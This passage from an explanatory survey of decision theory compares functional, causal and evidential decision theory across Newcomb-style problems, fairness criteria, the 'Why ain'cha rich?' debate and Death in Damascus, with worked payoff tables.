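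Fiona could toss a coin. If the copy's coin lands independently of hers, she wins half the time, but randomizing helps less in a modified game where each player takes one of ten numbered boxes. Beforehand, someone works out how likely an FDT agent is to choose each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, or in the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. Because the ten probabilities add up to 1, the smallest is at most one tenth, so the FDT agent wins at most 10% of the time. It does best by choosing each box with equal probability. The tie then puts the money in box 1, so any other agent that can follow the reasoning takes box 1 and wins every time. The FDT agent expects $100,000 and the others get $1,000,000. With a thousand boxes, the FDT agent expects $1,000.

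In both games, the loser is a particular program with particular information. An FDT agent could win like any other agent if it knew what the copied agent had done and the copied agent itself did not. That makes the result less damaging to FDT as a theory. It also means that identifying exactly which agents lose requires a measure of how similar two programs must be for their choices to be linked, and FDT still lacks one.

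### When everyone gets the result of one simulation

The button game seems clearly designed to target Fiona. The next case looks much more like Newcomb's problem. Before the players arrive, a predictor simulates an FDT agent facing this problem. She puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes one box and leaves it empty otherwise. Box A holds $1,000 as usual. She then offers the same boxes to everyone and tells them what she has done, except for what the simulated agent chose.

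An FDT agent treats the simulated FDT agent's choice as tied to its own, so it reasons as it does in Newcomb's problem and takes one box. A CDT agent works out that the simulated agent took one box and that box B is therefore full, so it takes both. An EDT agent can do the same, because once it knows what an FDT agent does, its own choice is no further evidence about what is in the box.

The predictor could equally well simulate a CDT or an EDT agent. The table is based on the assumptions that every player can work out what the simulated agent did, and that only a player with the same theory as that agent regards its own choice as tied to the simulation's.

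| Predictor simulates | FDT player gets | CDT player gets | EDT player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| an FDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| a CDT agent | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| an EDT agent | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

In each row, players who make the same choice get the same amount, but FDT still comes last in the first row. The gap equals the sum in box A, which is only $1,000 here. If box A holds $900,000, the FDT player still takes only box B and gets $1,000,000, while the others get $1,900,000.

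Suppose the predictor tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and an FDT agent on tails, so that she can't be accused of singling out FDT. The FDT player takes one box and gets nothing on heads and $1,000,000 on tails, for an average of $500,000. If it took both boxes, it would get $1,000 either way. The CDT player takes both boxes and gets $1,000 on heads and $1,001,000 on tails, for an average of $501,000. CDT therefore averages $1,000 more than FDT, even though each theory was equally likely to be simulated.

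Another complaint is that a predictor scenario can give the simulated player a false belief. If the predictor announces that she ran a simulation before the player came in, the simulated player hears this too, but the announcement is false in its case. She can fix this by saying, "Either I have already simulated an FDT agent, or you are that simulation." Then neither player believes anything false, and an FDT agent still has the same reason to take one box.

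The FDT player hasn't obviously made a mistake. By being the sort of agent that takes one box, it gets the box filled for everybody, and the CDT player profits without contributing. If FDT agents took both boxes, every player would get only $1,000. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears superior to its rivals in *all* fair problems, and they wrote that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair one that FDT loses. This case meets their definition of fairness as worded. They could reply that it's unfair because the FDT player's choice determines what is in the box and the CDT player's doesn't, so the two aren't in the same situation. That may be right, but causal decision theorists make a very similar complaint about one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

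### When the agent can out-think the predictor

In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, the agent faces Newcomb's boxes and has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, so she reasons about it in general terms. The agent can run the predictor's program and read the forecast, which tells it what is in box B. Whatever box B contains, taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more than taking box B alone, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent's program, so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't calculate the forecast might have taken only box B and got $1,000,000.

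Bargaining can produce the same reversal. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A person who knows that her opponent can predict her writes 9. The opponent foresees this, so its best option is to write 1. It would probably have done better if it couldn't predict her, since she would have had less reason to risk such a high number.

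Whether Agent Simulates Predictor is fair depends on how the predictor treats powerful agents that take one box. If she recognizes all of them, every one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and every two-boxer gets $1,000, so the problem is fair. An agent that takes both boxes then loses because it based its choice on its knowledge of the forecast. But if she can only follow simple programs, she may expect a complicated one-boxer to take both boxes. Two one-boxers would then have different prospects because they reason differently, and the problem would be unfair.

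It isn't clear what FDT recommends here. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should leave the $1,000 behind even when it can see that box B is full, so presumably they would say the same when it has calculated that the box is full. But the agent would have to suppose that a calculation it has just finished would have come out differently if it had chosen differently, and FDT has no agreed account of how to do that.

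Some people defend the problem's fairness by imagining a long series of such games in which the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, so that only the agent's pattern of behaviour matters, however complicated its program is. But this changes what the game tests, because a CDT agent now also has a causal reason to take one box. Yudkowsky points out that it will give up $1,000 today if doing so raises its expected winnings in later rounds by more than that. In a series of known length, the agent has no such reason in the last round. A predictor who knows this leaves the box empty in that round, which removes the reason in the round before, and so on back to the start.

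### What a valid Newcomb problem requires

Neal lists thirteen conditions for a Newcomb set-up to be a genuine test of whether to take one box or two. Some are routine. For instance, the participants must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and they must care only about the money they win in this one game.

Three of the conditions matter more for comparing decision theories. The participants must include some people who will take one box, some who will take both, and some who think carefully. The predictor must be right with the same probability R about one-boxers and two-boxers. Nothing a participant knows while deliberating should change how likely she thinks the forecast is to be right, whichever choice she is considering. This last condition fails for the contestant who knows that Cassandra expects philosophy students to take both boxes.

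Neal also considers a less obvious failure. Suppose the student has just started her course, hasn't heard what her classmates think, and used to be a military intelligence officer. Cassandra might be 99% accurate about philosophy students in general but very poor at predicting the few with that background. If the student suspects this, she can't rely on the 99% figure.

Neal tolerates a few unusual participants of this kind, but he rejects a problem as invalid if its conditions fail for people who follow one of the decision procedures it is meant to test. This is close to requiring that agents who make the same choice fare equally well. If the conditions hold for followers of both EDT and CDT, a one-boxer from either group should assign the same probability R to the box being full. Neal's requirement may be hard to meet for agents that understand themselves well. If a CDT agent knows that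 it always follows CDT and that the predictor only looked up its theory, it can tell before choosing that the box is empty. The conditions can still hold if the predictor foresees the act itself, including any lapse from CDT.

Fairness is even harder to establish when participants can decide by tossing a coin. In one of Neal's examples, half the participants take one box with a probability of 0.8 and the other half with a probability of 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart forecasts one box for the first group and two for the second, and is right 80% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the forecast was "one box". Once she has tossed her coin, she knows the forecast is right if the coin landed on one box and wrong if it landed on two. Neal would accept such a case under a weaker condition, which requires only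 that the participant think the forecast 80% likely to be right before she tosses. Yudkowsky avoids the issue by assuming that nobody has a coin or that the predictor can foresee how it lands.

If a set-up meets all of Neal's conditions and R is above 0.5005, EDT and CDT disagree about what to choose. This doesn't show that the participants who end up richer chose better. Neal describes valid versions that someone could run with present-day methods, and he would still take both boxes in them, even though one-boxers would win more on average.

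### Does the definition favour FDT?

A causal decision theorist may suspect that Yudkowsky and Soares defined the class of fair problems to fit the ones FDT wins. Yudkowsky's account gives some grounds for this. Gloria wins every decision-determined problem because he defined her as the agent who does. He also says that nobody can outperform a CDT agent on action-determined problems. (The game of acting differently from Carl is an exception if it counts as action-determined.) If the payoff depends only on some feature of an agent, a procedure that chooses that feature to maximize the payoff will be hard to beat. So a theory's success within its own class of problems is weak evidence that the class is the right one to consider.

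The causal theorist can offer a different standard, that a problem is unfair if it penalizes the act with the best causal effects. Schwarz takes this view of the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. He says that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, yet nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box gets a million. By this standard, Newcomb's predictor is unfair to people who choose well. But CDT by definition recommends the act with the best causal effects, so no fair problem could ever penalize CDT for its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably object that the claim that a problem rewards irrationality isn't a stand-alone argument against a new theory when the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational.

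They can add that their restriction doesn't name any theory. An agent that picks the option that comes first alphabetically gets the million, and so would a CDT agent that took one box by accident, if the predictor foresaw the accident. This answers the charge that they wrote FDT into the definition, but it doesn't show that their definition is better than the strictest one, which doesn't name a theory either. Yudkowsky admits that there is something fair-sounding about judging an agent only by what it has actually done.

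His better argument is that every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, so an agent that can handle the wider class loses nothing on the narrower one. He doesn't widen the class again to include problems whose payoffs depend on the agent's whole disposition, and there is a good reason not to that doesn't depend on FDT. Once Newcomb's Revenge is included, doing well in one problem can lose an agent money in another, since being a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem forfeits the million in Revenge. If payoffs depend only on choices within each problem, an agent that can tell which problem it faces never has to make this trade-off. The games against a copy are still an exception.

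A causal theorist can still object that we make decisions for the effects of our acts, so a predictor who rewards the decision itself is no more relevant than one who pays people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky replies with Parfit's driver, who has no views about rationality and only wants to make $80, so she tries to tell which passengers will pay. People make forecasts like this all the time, and he argues that CDT miscalculates even if the forecasts are only 0.0001 better than chance. He is right about the calculation, but the error often doesn't change the choice. If a Newcomb predictor is 50.01% accurate, one-boxers get $500,100 on average and two-boxers get $500,900, so Gloria would take both boxes too.

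The driver example supports letting predictions count, but it doesn't fit neatly inside Yudkowsky's class. He concedes that how people reason affects how easily they blush, and that some people sincerely believe they will pay and then don't. A driver who goes by blushes and sincerity responds partly to the passenger's reasoning and beliefs, so two passengers who would both pay may not have the same chance of a lift.

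## Does Newcomb's problem only reward irrational agents?

One-boxers in Newcomb's problem predictably end up richer than two-boxers, and they have long taunted their opponents with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. If they are right, Newcomb's problem is little better than a procedure-punishing scenario, such as one where the predictor punishes agents simply for using CDT, and two-boxers' smaller winnings are no evidence against CDT.

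### The argument and the disputed step

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, give a careful version of the argument, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, restates in nearly the same words. In outline it runs:

1. One-boxing in Newcomb problems has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that premise 1 is true.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
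4. So CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option in Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it's rational to take one box.

Causal theorists accept the first two premises. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Causal theorists can also accept step 3 if it only means that people who take one box will leave with more money on average. But they reject the inference that one-boxing is therefore rational. The phrase "worse option" in step 4 makes that inference look like a smaller step than it is, because it suggests that a two-boxer would have got more by taking one box. Causal theorists think she would have got $1,000 less.

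Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, considers filling the gap with the premise that a choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. But an act's expected return in this sense is its expected utility according to EDT, so using the premise means assuming what the argument is supposed to prove. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers foreseeably get richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose rationally, so causal theorists need to offer a better one.

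### Rewarding irrationality in advance

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, proposed that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, quotes this with approval and adds that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since nobody thinks taking one box causes the money to appear.

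Lewis then asks whether one-boxers should accept this moral too. Could a predictor pre-reward choices that are irrational by *their* standard? He imagines that the predictor changes sides and announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice EDT forbids. With Newcomb's sums, EDT favours one-boxing exactly when the million is more than 0.001 more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. There are three possibilities:

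- EDT forbids one-boxing. Then one-boxers almost certainly find the million and two-boxers almost certainly don't, so EDT recommends one-boxing after all.
- EDT forbids two-boxing. Then two-boxers almost certainly find the million, so EDT recommends two-boxing after all.
- EDT forbids neither. Then the predictor never leaves the million, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, and EDT forbids one-boxing after all.

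A predictor cannot truthfully announce that he pre-rewards choices that are irrational according to EDT, because EDT would then recommend those choices. He can reward them only by surprise. Newcomb's predictor, however, can announce that he pre-rewards choices that are irrational according to CDT, because the announcement doesn't change which act has the better effects once the boxes are ready.

Some people objected to Lewis that an EDT agent might be certain that she will choose rationally, infer that there is no million, and so take both boxes. The probability of her taking one box would then be zero, so the probability of the million given that she takes one box would be undefined. Lewis answers that someone who is still deliberating can't already be certain what she will do.

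Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently think that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing, and one-boxers can consistently disagree. But Lewis's proof only covers predictors that respond to choices. A predictor could instead announce that she will pay everyone except followers of EDT, and knowing this won't help them, because nothing they choose affects whether they qualify. So one-boxers must also admit that some predictors foreseeably make rational agents poor, and they need to explain why Newcomb's predictor isn't one of them.

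### Equal opportunities

Causal theorists have tried to show that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational agents. If the predictor is 99% accurate, 99 out of 100 two-boxers find box B empty and could have won at most $1,000. Nearly all the one-boxers could have won $1,001,000 but took only $1,000,000. On this view, the one-boxers won more because they had better opportunities, even though they used them slightly less well.

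Wells illustrates the point with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a reliable observer puts the million in the opaque box if she judges that the player has blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who takes one box every month usually gets $1,000,000, while a green-eyed player who takes both usually gets $1,000. The blue-eyed player still gives up $1,000 each time by leaving the other box. If people with blue eyes also tended to take one box, one-boxers would be far richer on average, but because of their eye color, not their choices. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan and fills the box for people with a certain neural property. He thinks this property would explain one-boxers' wealth just as eye color does in Bluecomb.

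In *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, a post on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but this is not evidence for CDT.

Schwarz's dinner punishes guests for their decision procedure, and a one-boxer can reply that Newcomb's problem doesn't. The menu depends on the theory a guest has endorsed, so an evidential theorist gets rat meat or bread whatever he orders. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box depend on the predicted choice, so even a lifelong causal theorist will find the million there if the predictor expects him to take one box. Bluecomb also differs from Newcomb's problem, as Wells acknowledges in a footnote. A player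 who knows her eye colour learns nothing more about the box from her own choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Bluecomb therefore shows that we can't infer that a player chose well just from how much money she gets, but EDT gives the right answer there.

A causal theorist will say that it doesn't matter what determined the menu, because each guest can only order from the one she has. Once the predictor has left, a two-boxer with an empty box can't choose the million, just as an evidential theorist can't choose a good dinner if her menu has none. The dispute is now about whether the contents of the box are part of an agent's circumstances, like her eye colour, or something she can take credit for.

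In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed objects to defending two-boxers on the grounds that they had no opportunity to win more. In a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a man does something of his own accord, but someone else is standing by to make him do it if he wavers. Advocates of these cases typically say that the man had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also use the "no opportunity" defence for two-boxers. Causal theorists who reject the usual view of Frankfurt cases can still use it.

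### Betting on the Yankees

In 2008, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a case in which CDT seems to do better than EDT in the long run. The Yankees win 90% of a long series of baseball games against the Red Sox. Before each game, the agent must choose one of two bets.

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

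Before an EDT agent bets on a game between the Red Sox and the Yankees, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If he says she will win, she bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays $1. If he says she will lose, she again bets on the Red Sox, because she would lose $1 on them and $2 on the Yankees. She therefore always bets on a team that loses 90% of the time, and she loses an average of 70 cents per game (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70).

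A CDT agent reasons that her bet has no effect on the game. If she has no idea which bet she will make, the predictor's message doesn't change her view that the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning, so she bets on them and gains an average of 70 cents per game.

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells explains the trouble with the average by separating the agent's view before the predictor speaks from her view afterwards. Over a hundred typical games, the results divide up like this:

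| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 90 games, +$90 | 10 games, −$20 | +$70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 10 games, +$20 | 90 games, −$90 | −$70 |

When both bettors hear the same message, the one who backs the Red Sox does $1 better per game. She still ends up poorer because she hears bad news nine times as often as the other bettor. An evidential theorist can say that she bet correctly given what she had been told.

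This defence looks very similar to the causal theorist's account of Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers when box B has the same contents, but they end up poorer because their box B is empty far more often. But the bettor has heard the predictor's message when she chooses, whereas a player in Newcomb's problem can't see into box B. Evidential theorists think this difference is decisive, while causal theorists think it is irrelevant.

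The example also doesn't clearly favour causal theorists. Wells shows that CDT doesn't consistently recommend the Yankees to an agent who has beliefs about how she will bet. Suppose the predictor tells her that she will lose, and she expects to bet on the Yankees. Then she should conclude that the Red Sox will win and bet on them instead. But if she expects to bet on the Red Sox and lose, she should conclude that the Yankees will win and switch back. CDT favours the Yankees only when she thinks they have more than a two-thirds chance, and she can't believe that while expecting to bet on them and lose. If she and an EDT agent could each silence the predictor for the whole series for a small fee, both would pay it and they would do equally well. So the 70-cent profit depends on Arntzenius's assumption that a CDT agent has no beliefs about how she will bet.

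### What must two agents have in common?

Transparent boxes raise the same issue for one-boxers. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow, 2021) presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. They recall an earlier game in which everyone could see into both boxes. Erica and Chloe each saw that one box was empty. Fred, another player, saw $1,000,000 in one of his, took only that box and left $1,000 in the other. Erica agrees with Chloe that Fred chose badly, although he ended up much richer than either of them. She explains that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice, whereas she and Chloe faced the same choice when they couldn't see the contents.

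Ahmed takes the same view in his book. According to Schwarz, he thinks an outcome counts as foreseeable only if the agent could foresee it from her evidence when she chose. Schwarz replies that evaluating a decision rule by its expected payoff on the agent's evidence, using ordinary conditional probabilities, only checks whether the rule agrees with EDT. Schwarz compares agents only if everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the boxes. He admits he has no justification for this that an evidential theorist would have to accept. Defenders of FDT disagree with both Ahmed and Schwarz, since they count everyone who plays with transparent boxes as facing the same problem and regard Fred as a success.

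The three views give different winners:

| What two agents must share for a fair comparison | Winner with an opaque box | Winner with transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything they can't cause (CDT) | two-boxers | two-boxers |
| Their information when they choose (EDT) | one-boxers | two-boxers |
| The general type of problem (FDT) | one-boxers | one-boxers |

We could require that two agents' circumstances differ only in what they choose and in whatever their choices make a difference to. To apply this rule to Newcomb's problem, though, we would first have to decide which decision theory is right. The rule does exclude Bluecomb and the dinner, since nobody's choice makes a difference to her eye colour or her past endorsements. But the theories disagree about what "making a difference" means. For a causal theorist it means causing something, so the contents of box B don't count, because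 the box was already full or empty. For an evidential theorist it means being evidence for something, so the contents do count. A defender of FDT includes whatever depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure.

So Lewis's word "standoff" seems accurate. Schwarz goes further and concludes that arguments of this kind always beg the question. The deadlock protects EDT as well as CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that EDT is flawed but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this. They point out that FDT and other theories agree with EDT about that case.

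### A fair coin and a predictor

Wells tried to break the deadlock with a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT agents still end up poorer. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The agent has to take the box, but she can either pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. She should take it for free, because on average that gains her $1,000, while buying it loses her $2,000.

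Wells then adds a predictor and a light. After the distributor fills the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it and sets the light by the following rule.

| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | light on | coin toss decides |
| Box holds the invoice | coin toss decides | light off |

The agent can look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Suppose the forecasts are perfect. If the light is on, an EDT agent reasons that buying the box would be a sure sign that it holds the cheque, because the light would be off if the predictor had foreseen a purchase and the box held the invoice. Buying is therefore worth $3,000 to her, while taking the box for free is worth about $2,667, because the cheque is then only two-thirds likely. If the light is off, taking the box for free would be a sure sign of the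 invoice and a loss of $4,000, while buying it would mean a one-third chance of the cheque and an expected loss of about $3,667. She therefore buys the box whether the light is on or off.

An EDT agent who understands herself can foresee that looking at the light will lead her to buy. She therefore prefers to pay $2,000 to avoid looking and then take the box for free, and she loses an average of $1,000 per game. A CDT agent looks at the light, ignores it and takes the box for free, gaining an average of $1,000 per game. Wells argues that the EDT agent can't blame her losses on worse opportunities, because a fair coin decided what was in the box before the predictor did anything.

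An EDT agent would do as well as a CDT agent if she could commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells replies that CDT agents can't commit in advance either, yet they still make money, so the inability to commit doesn't explain why EDT agents do worse.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has found a decision problem in which EDT agents have the same opportunities as CDT agents but end up worse off. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also offers a different case in which CDT agents end up worse off despite having the same opportunities. According to Weatherson, part of Ahmed's reply is that the two agents aren't in equivalent situations when they decide whether to pay the fee, because each knows she will follow her own theory in the later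 decision. A CDT agent who expected to switch to EDT before then would also pay the fee.

Weatherson thinks that this reply, if it works, also defeats the original argument against CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent expects box B to be empty and the EDT agent expects it to be full. If different expectations about oneself make a comparison unfair, this one is unfair too. The cases aren't quite parallel, because the expectations in Newcomb's problem differ because of the choice we are evaluating, while those in Wells's game differ because of a later choice. An evidential theorist could reasonably insist on this distinction. But the EDT agent's later choice also comes from following EDT, so it's hard to see why a comparison of the theories over the whole game should leave it out.

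### A ranking that depends on an irrelevant number

Weatherson also offers his own case, to which he thinks Ahmed's reply doesn't apply. An agent sees how a fair coin lands, then says "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin hears her and guesses how it landed. He has already predicted, almost perfectly, what she would say after heads and after tails. If what she says gives him no information, or surprises him, he guesses by tossing his own coin. Her payoffs are in units of utility.

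| Coin | Agent says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, any sensible agent says "Up". After tails, an EDT agent expects 44 from saying "Down", because the demon will have foreseen it and will guess tails. She expects only 34 from saying "Up", because the demon will have foreseen that she says "Up" either way and will guess at random. So she says "Down" after tails and "Up" after heads, and the demon guesses right every time. She gets 44 after tails and 40 after heads, an average of 42.

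Causal theorists disagree about this case. In Gallow's version of CDT, the agent compares saying "Up" after tails with saying "Down", under each prediction the demon might have made. If he predicted "Up", saying "Up" is worth 12 more (34 against 22). If he predicted "Down", saying "Up" is worth 4 less (40 against 44). Since 12 is more than 4, the agent says "Up" after tails as well as after heads. The demon learns nothing, and the agent averages 127, the mean of 40, 400, 40 and 28. On some other versions of CDT, she should say "Down" after tails, as on EDT.

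Weatherson points out that if we replace the payoff of 400 with another positive number *x*, both agents choose as before, but the follower of Gallow's theory averages (108 + *x*)/4. If *x* is 50, she averages 39.5 and the EDT agent does better with 42. The long-run ranking therefore depends on *x*, even though *x* only matters after heads, where both agents say "Up", and has no bearing on the choice the two theories disagree about. Weatherson concludes that followers of EDT can't consistently use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, but he doesn't conclude that EDT is false. He also doesn't extend the criticism to defenders of theories like FDT, who may judge a choice by the strategy it belongs to.

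Long-run wealth can still favour a theory if its defender first says which agents may be compared. Evidential theorists can compare agents who have the same information, and causal theorists can compare agents whose boxes have the same contents. Each side is then consistent, but its choice of comparison already assumes most of the theory it is meant to support. A one-boxer who argues only that one-boxers are richer would also have to call the blue-eyed player and Fred rational.

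### Wealth created and wealth held

A causal theorist might deny that rational choices have anything to do with getting rich. Gallow's Chloe finds this too drastic and proposes that we count the wealth a choice creates instead of the wealth the agent ends up with. An heir's wealth alone doesn't make him a wise investor, so to judge his investing we would ask what his fortune would have been if he had invested differently.

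When there are two options, A and B, the wealth created by choosing A is

the sum over all states K of P(K | A) × [V(A in K) − V(B in K)],

where a state is a way things might be that the agent can't affect, and V is what an option pays in that state. Gallow assumes that the predictor is 90% accurate. One-boxers then have an average of $901,000 in front of them and take $900,000, so they create −$1,000. Two-boxers have an average of $101,000 in front of them and take all of it. They create $1,000, because taking one box would have brought them that much less.

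Erica asks why they shouldn't just compare how much each player's fortune grew, since hers grew by $1,000,000 and Chloe's by only $1,000. Chloe answers that the predictor could just as well have paid the million into Erica's bank account the day before. Leaving the $1,000 behind would then have added nothing to Erica's fortune, even though the game would be the same in every way that matters.

The proposal has an awkward consequence in another of Gallow's games. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take Y, and nothing if he expected her to take X. He is again right 90% of the time. An agent who takes X gets $10 on average but could have had $20 by taking Y, so she wastes $10. An agent who takes Y gets $20 but could have had $90 on average by taking X, so she wastes $70. Chloe says that one should take X because it wastes less, even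 though people who take X end up with half as much money on average as people who take Y. Erica again asks her why she isn't rich, and Chloe accepts that people can end up poor because they chose rationally.

This gives causal theorists a consistent way to connect riches with rationality, and it explains why we don't admire heirs for their inheritance. But it holds the predictor's decision fixed when working out what the other option would have paid, which one-boxers think is a mistake. Erica is still unconvinced at the end of the conversation, and she has no reason to change her mind unless she already accepts the causal way of comparing options.

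### How close is Newcomb's predictor to a punisher of CDT?

Consider a predictor who offers the same two boxes but fills box B for everyone except followers of CDT. If both predictors are perfect and foresee any lapses, the payoffs are:

| | Newcomb's predictor | Punisher of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT agent lapses and takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
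| Another agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Another agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The two cases are easy to confuse because the first row is the same in both columns. A CDT agent that follows its theory foreseeably gets $1,000 from either predictor, and in neither case can it cause the million to be in the box. But with Newcomb's predictor, the payoff depends on the agent's choice, whatever theory led to it, while the punisher fills or empties the box based only on the agent's theory.

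Newcomb's predictor differs clearly from the punisher only if he can foresee what an agent will do even when it departs from its theory. If he only checks which theory the agent follows, a CDT agent that lapses and takes one box will get nothing, just as it would from the punisher. Although his announced rule is about choices, he would in practice be sorting agents by theory, like the host of Schwarz's dinner.

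Causal theorists can accept all the figures in the table and still reply that the CDT agent that lapses has a full box in front of it and would have got $1,000 more by taking both. That is a reasonable defence of two-boxing, but it relies on CDT's own way of comparing options, as does the claim that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Both sides can dismiss the punisher, because it leaves box B empty for a CDT agent even if the agent does exactly what CDT's critics recommend.

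## What does it show when a predictor punishes every choice or takes an agent's money?

The argument over Newcomb's problem stalls because the two sides disagree about how much a two-boxer could have won. Critics of CDT and EDT have therefore looked for cases where an agent clearly could have kept its money. In some, a predictor punishes every choice. In others, the predictor sells the agent something or blackmails it.

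### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper popularized the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo and meets Death there, as Death knew he would.

Yudkowsky and Soares turn the story into a decision problem. Death predicts people perfectly and has already written in his appointment book where he will go. The agent can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. It survives only if Death goes to the other city, and it values survival at $1,000,000.

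| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent flees | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Death is always where the agent goes, so the agent gets $0 for staying or −$1,000 for fleeing. Every agent loses the million, so we can't use that loss to rank the theories. The theories differ in whether the agent saves $1,000 by staying. An EDT agent stays because fleeing is a sure sign that Death will be in Aleppo. An FDT agent also stays, because when it imagines fleeing, it imagines that Death's book lists Aleppo.

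A CDT agent has more trouble. Let p be its probability that Death will be in Damascus. Its choice can't affect what Death has written, so it uses the same p for both options:

- staying: (1 − p) × $1,000,000
- fleeing: p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The agent also knows that Death has foreseen its choice, so p must equal the agent's own confidence that it will stay. If it is 90% sure of staying, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000, so it decides to flee. But once it expects to flee, it expects Death to be in Aleppo, and staying looks better. An agent that changes its plan after every calculation could keep switching until Death arrives.

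Deliberational CDT is meant to stop the cycle. Arntzenius and the philosopher James Joyce developed it from a model of deliberation by Skyrms. The agent treats each calculation as new evidence about what it will do. It becomes somewhat more confident that it will choose the option that currently looks better, adjusts p to match, and calculates again. It stops when the two options look equally good:

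(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This gives p = 0.5005. The agent ends up 50.05% confident that it will stay and 49.95% confident that it will flee, and each option seems worth $499,500.

Joyce thinks the agent may then do either. Arntzenius thinks CDT only settles what the agent should believe. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares find this unattractive because they want a decision theory to guide action. If the agent picks a city at random with these probabilities, using a method that Death can predict but the agent can't, it flees 49.95% of the time and wastes $499.50 on average. A CDT agent could save this money by always staying, but only if it never noticed that it always stays, because noticing would make fleeing look better again.

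The wasted $500 is some evidence against deliberational CDT, since the agent knew it would meet Death in either city. A causal theorist can answer that an agent that fled would have survived if it had stayed. That is true if we hold Death's location fixed, but it doesn't help an agent that is certain Death has foreseen its choice.

### A coin that Death can't predict

Ahmed proposed a stronger test in 2014. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, someone waits until the agent has settled its beliefs and then offers it a truly random coin for $1. Death can't foresee how the coin will land, so an agent that lets the coin choose its city has a 50% chance of survival. Following the coin is worth

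0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

before the price. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $500,500, which would be right if staying earned a bonus of $1,000 and fleeing were free. Their argument works with either figure.) Without the coin the agent will certainly die, so EDT and FDT agents buy it.

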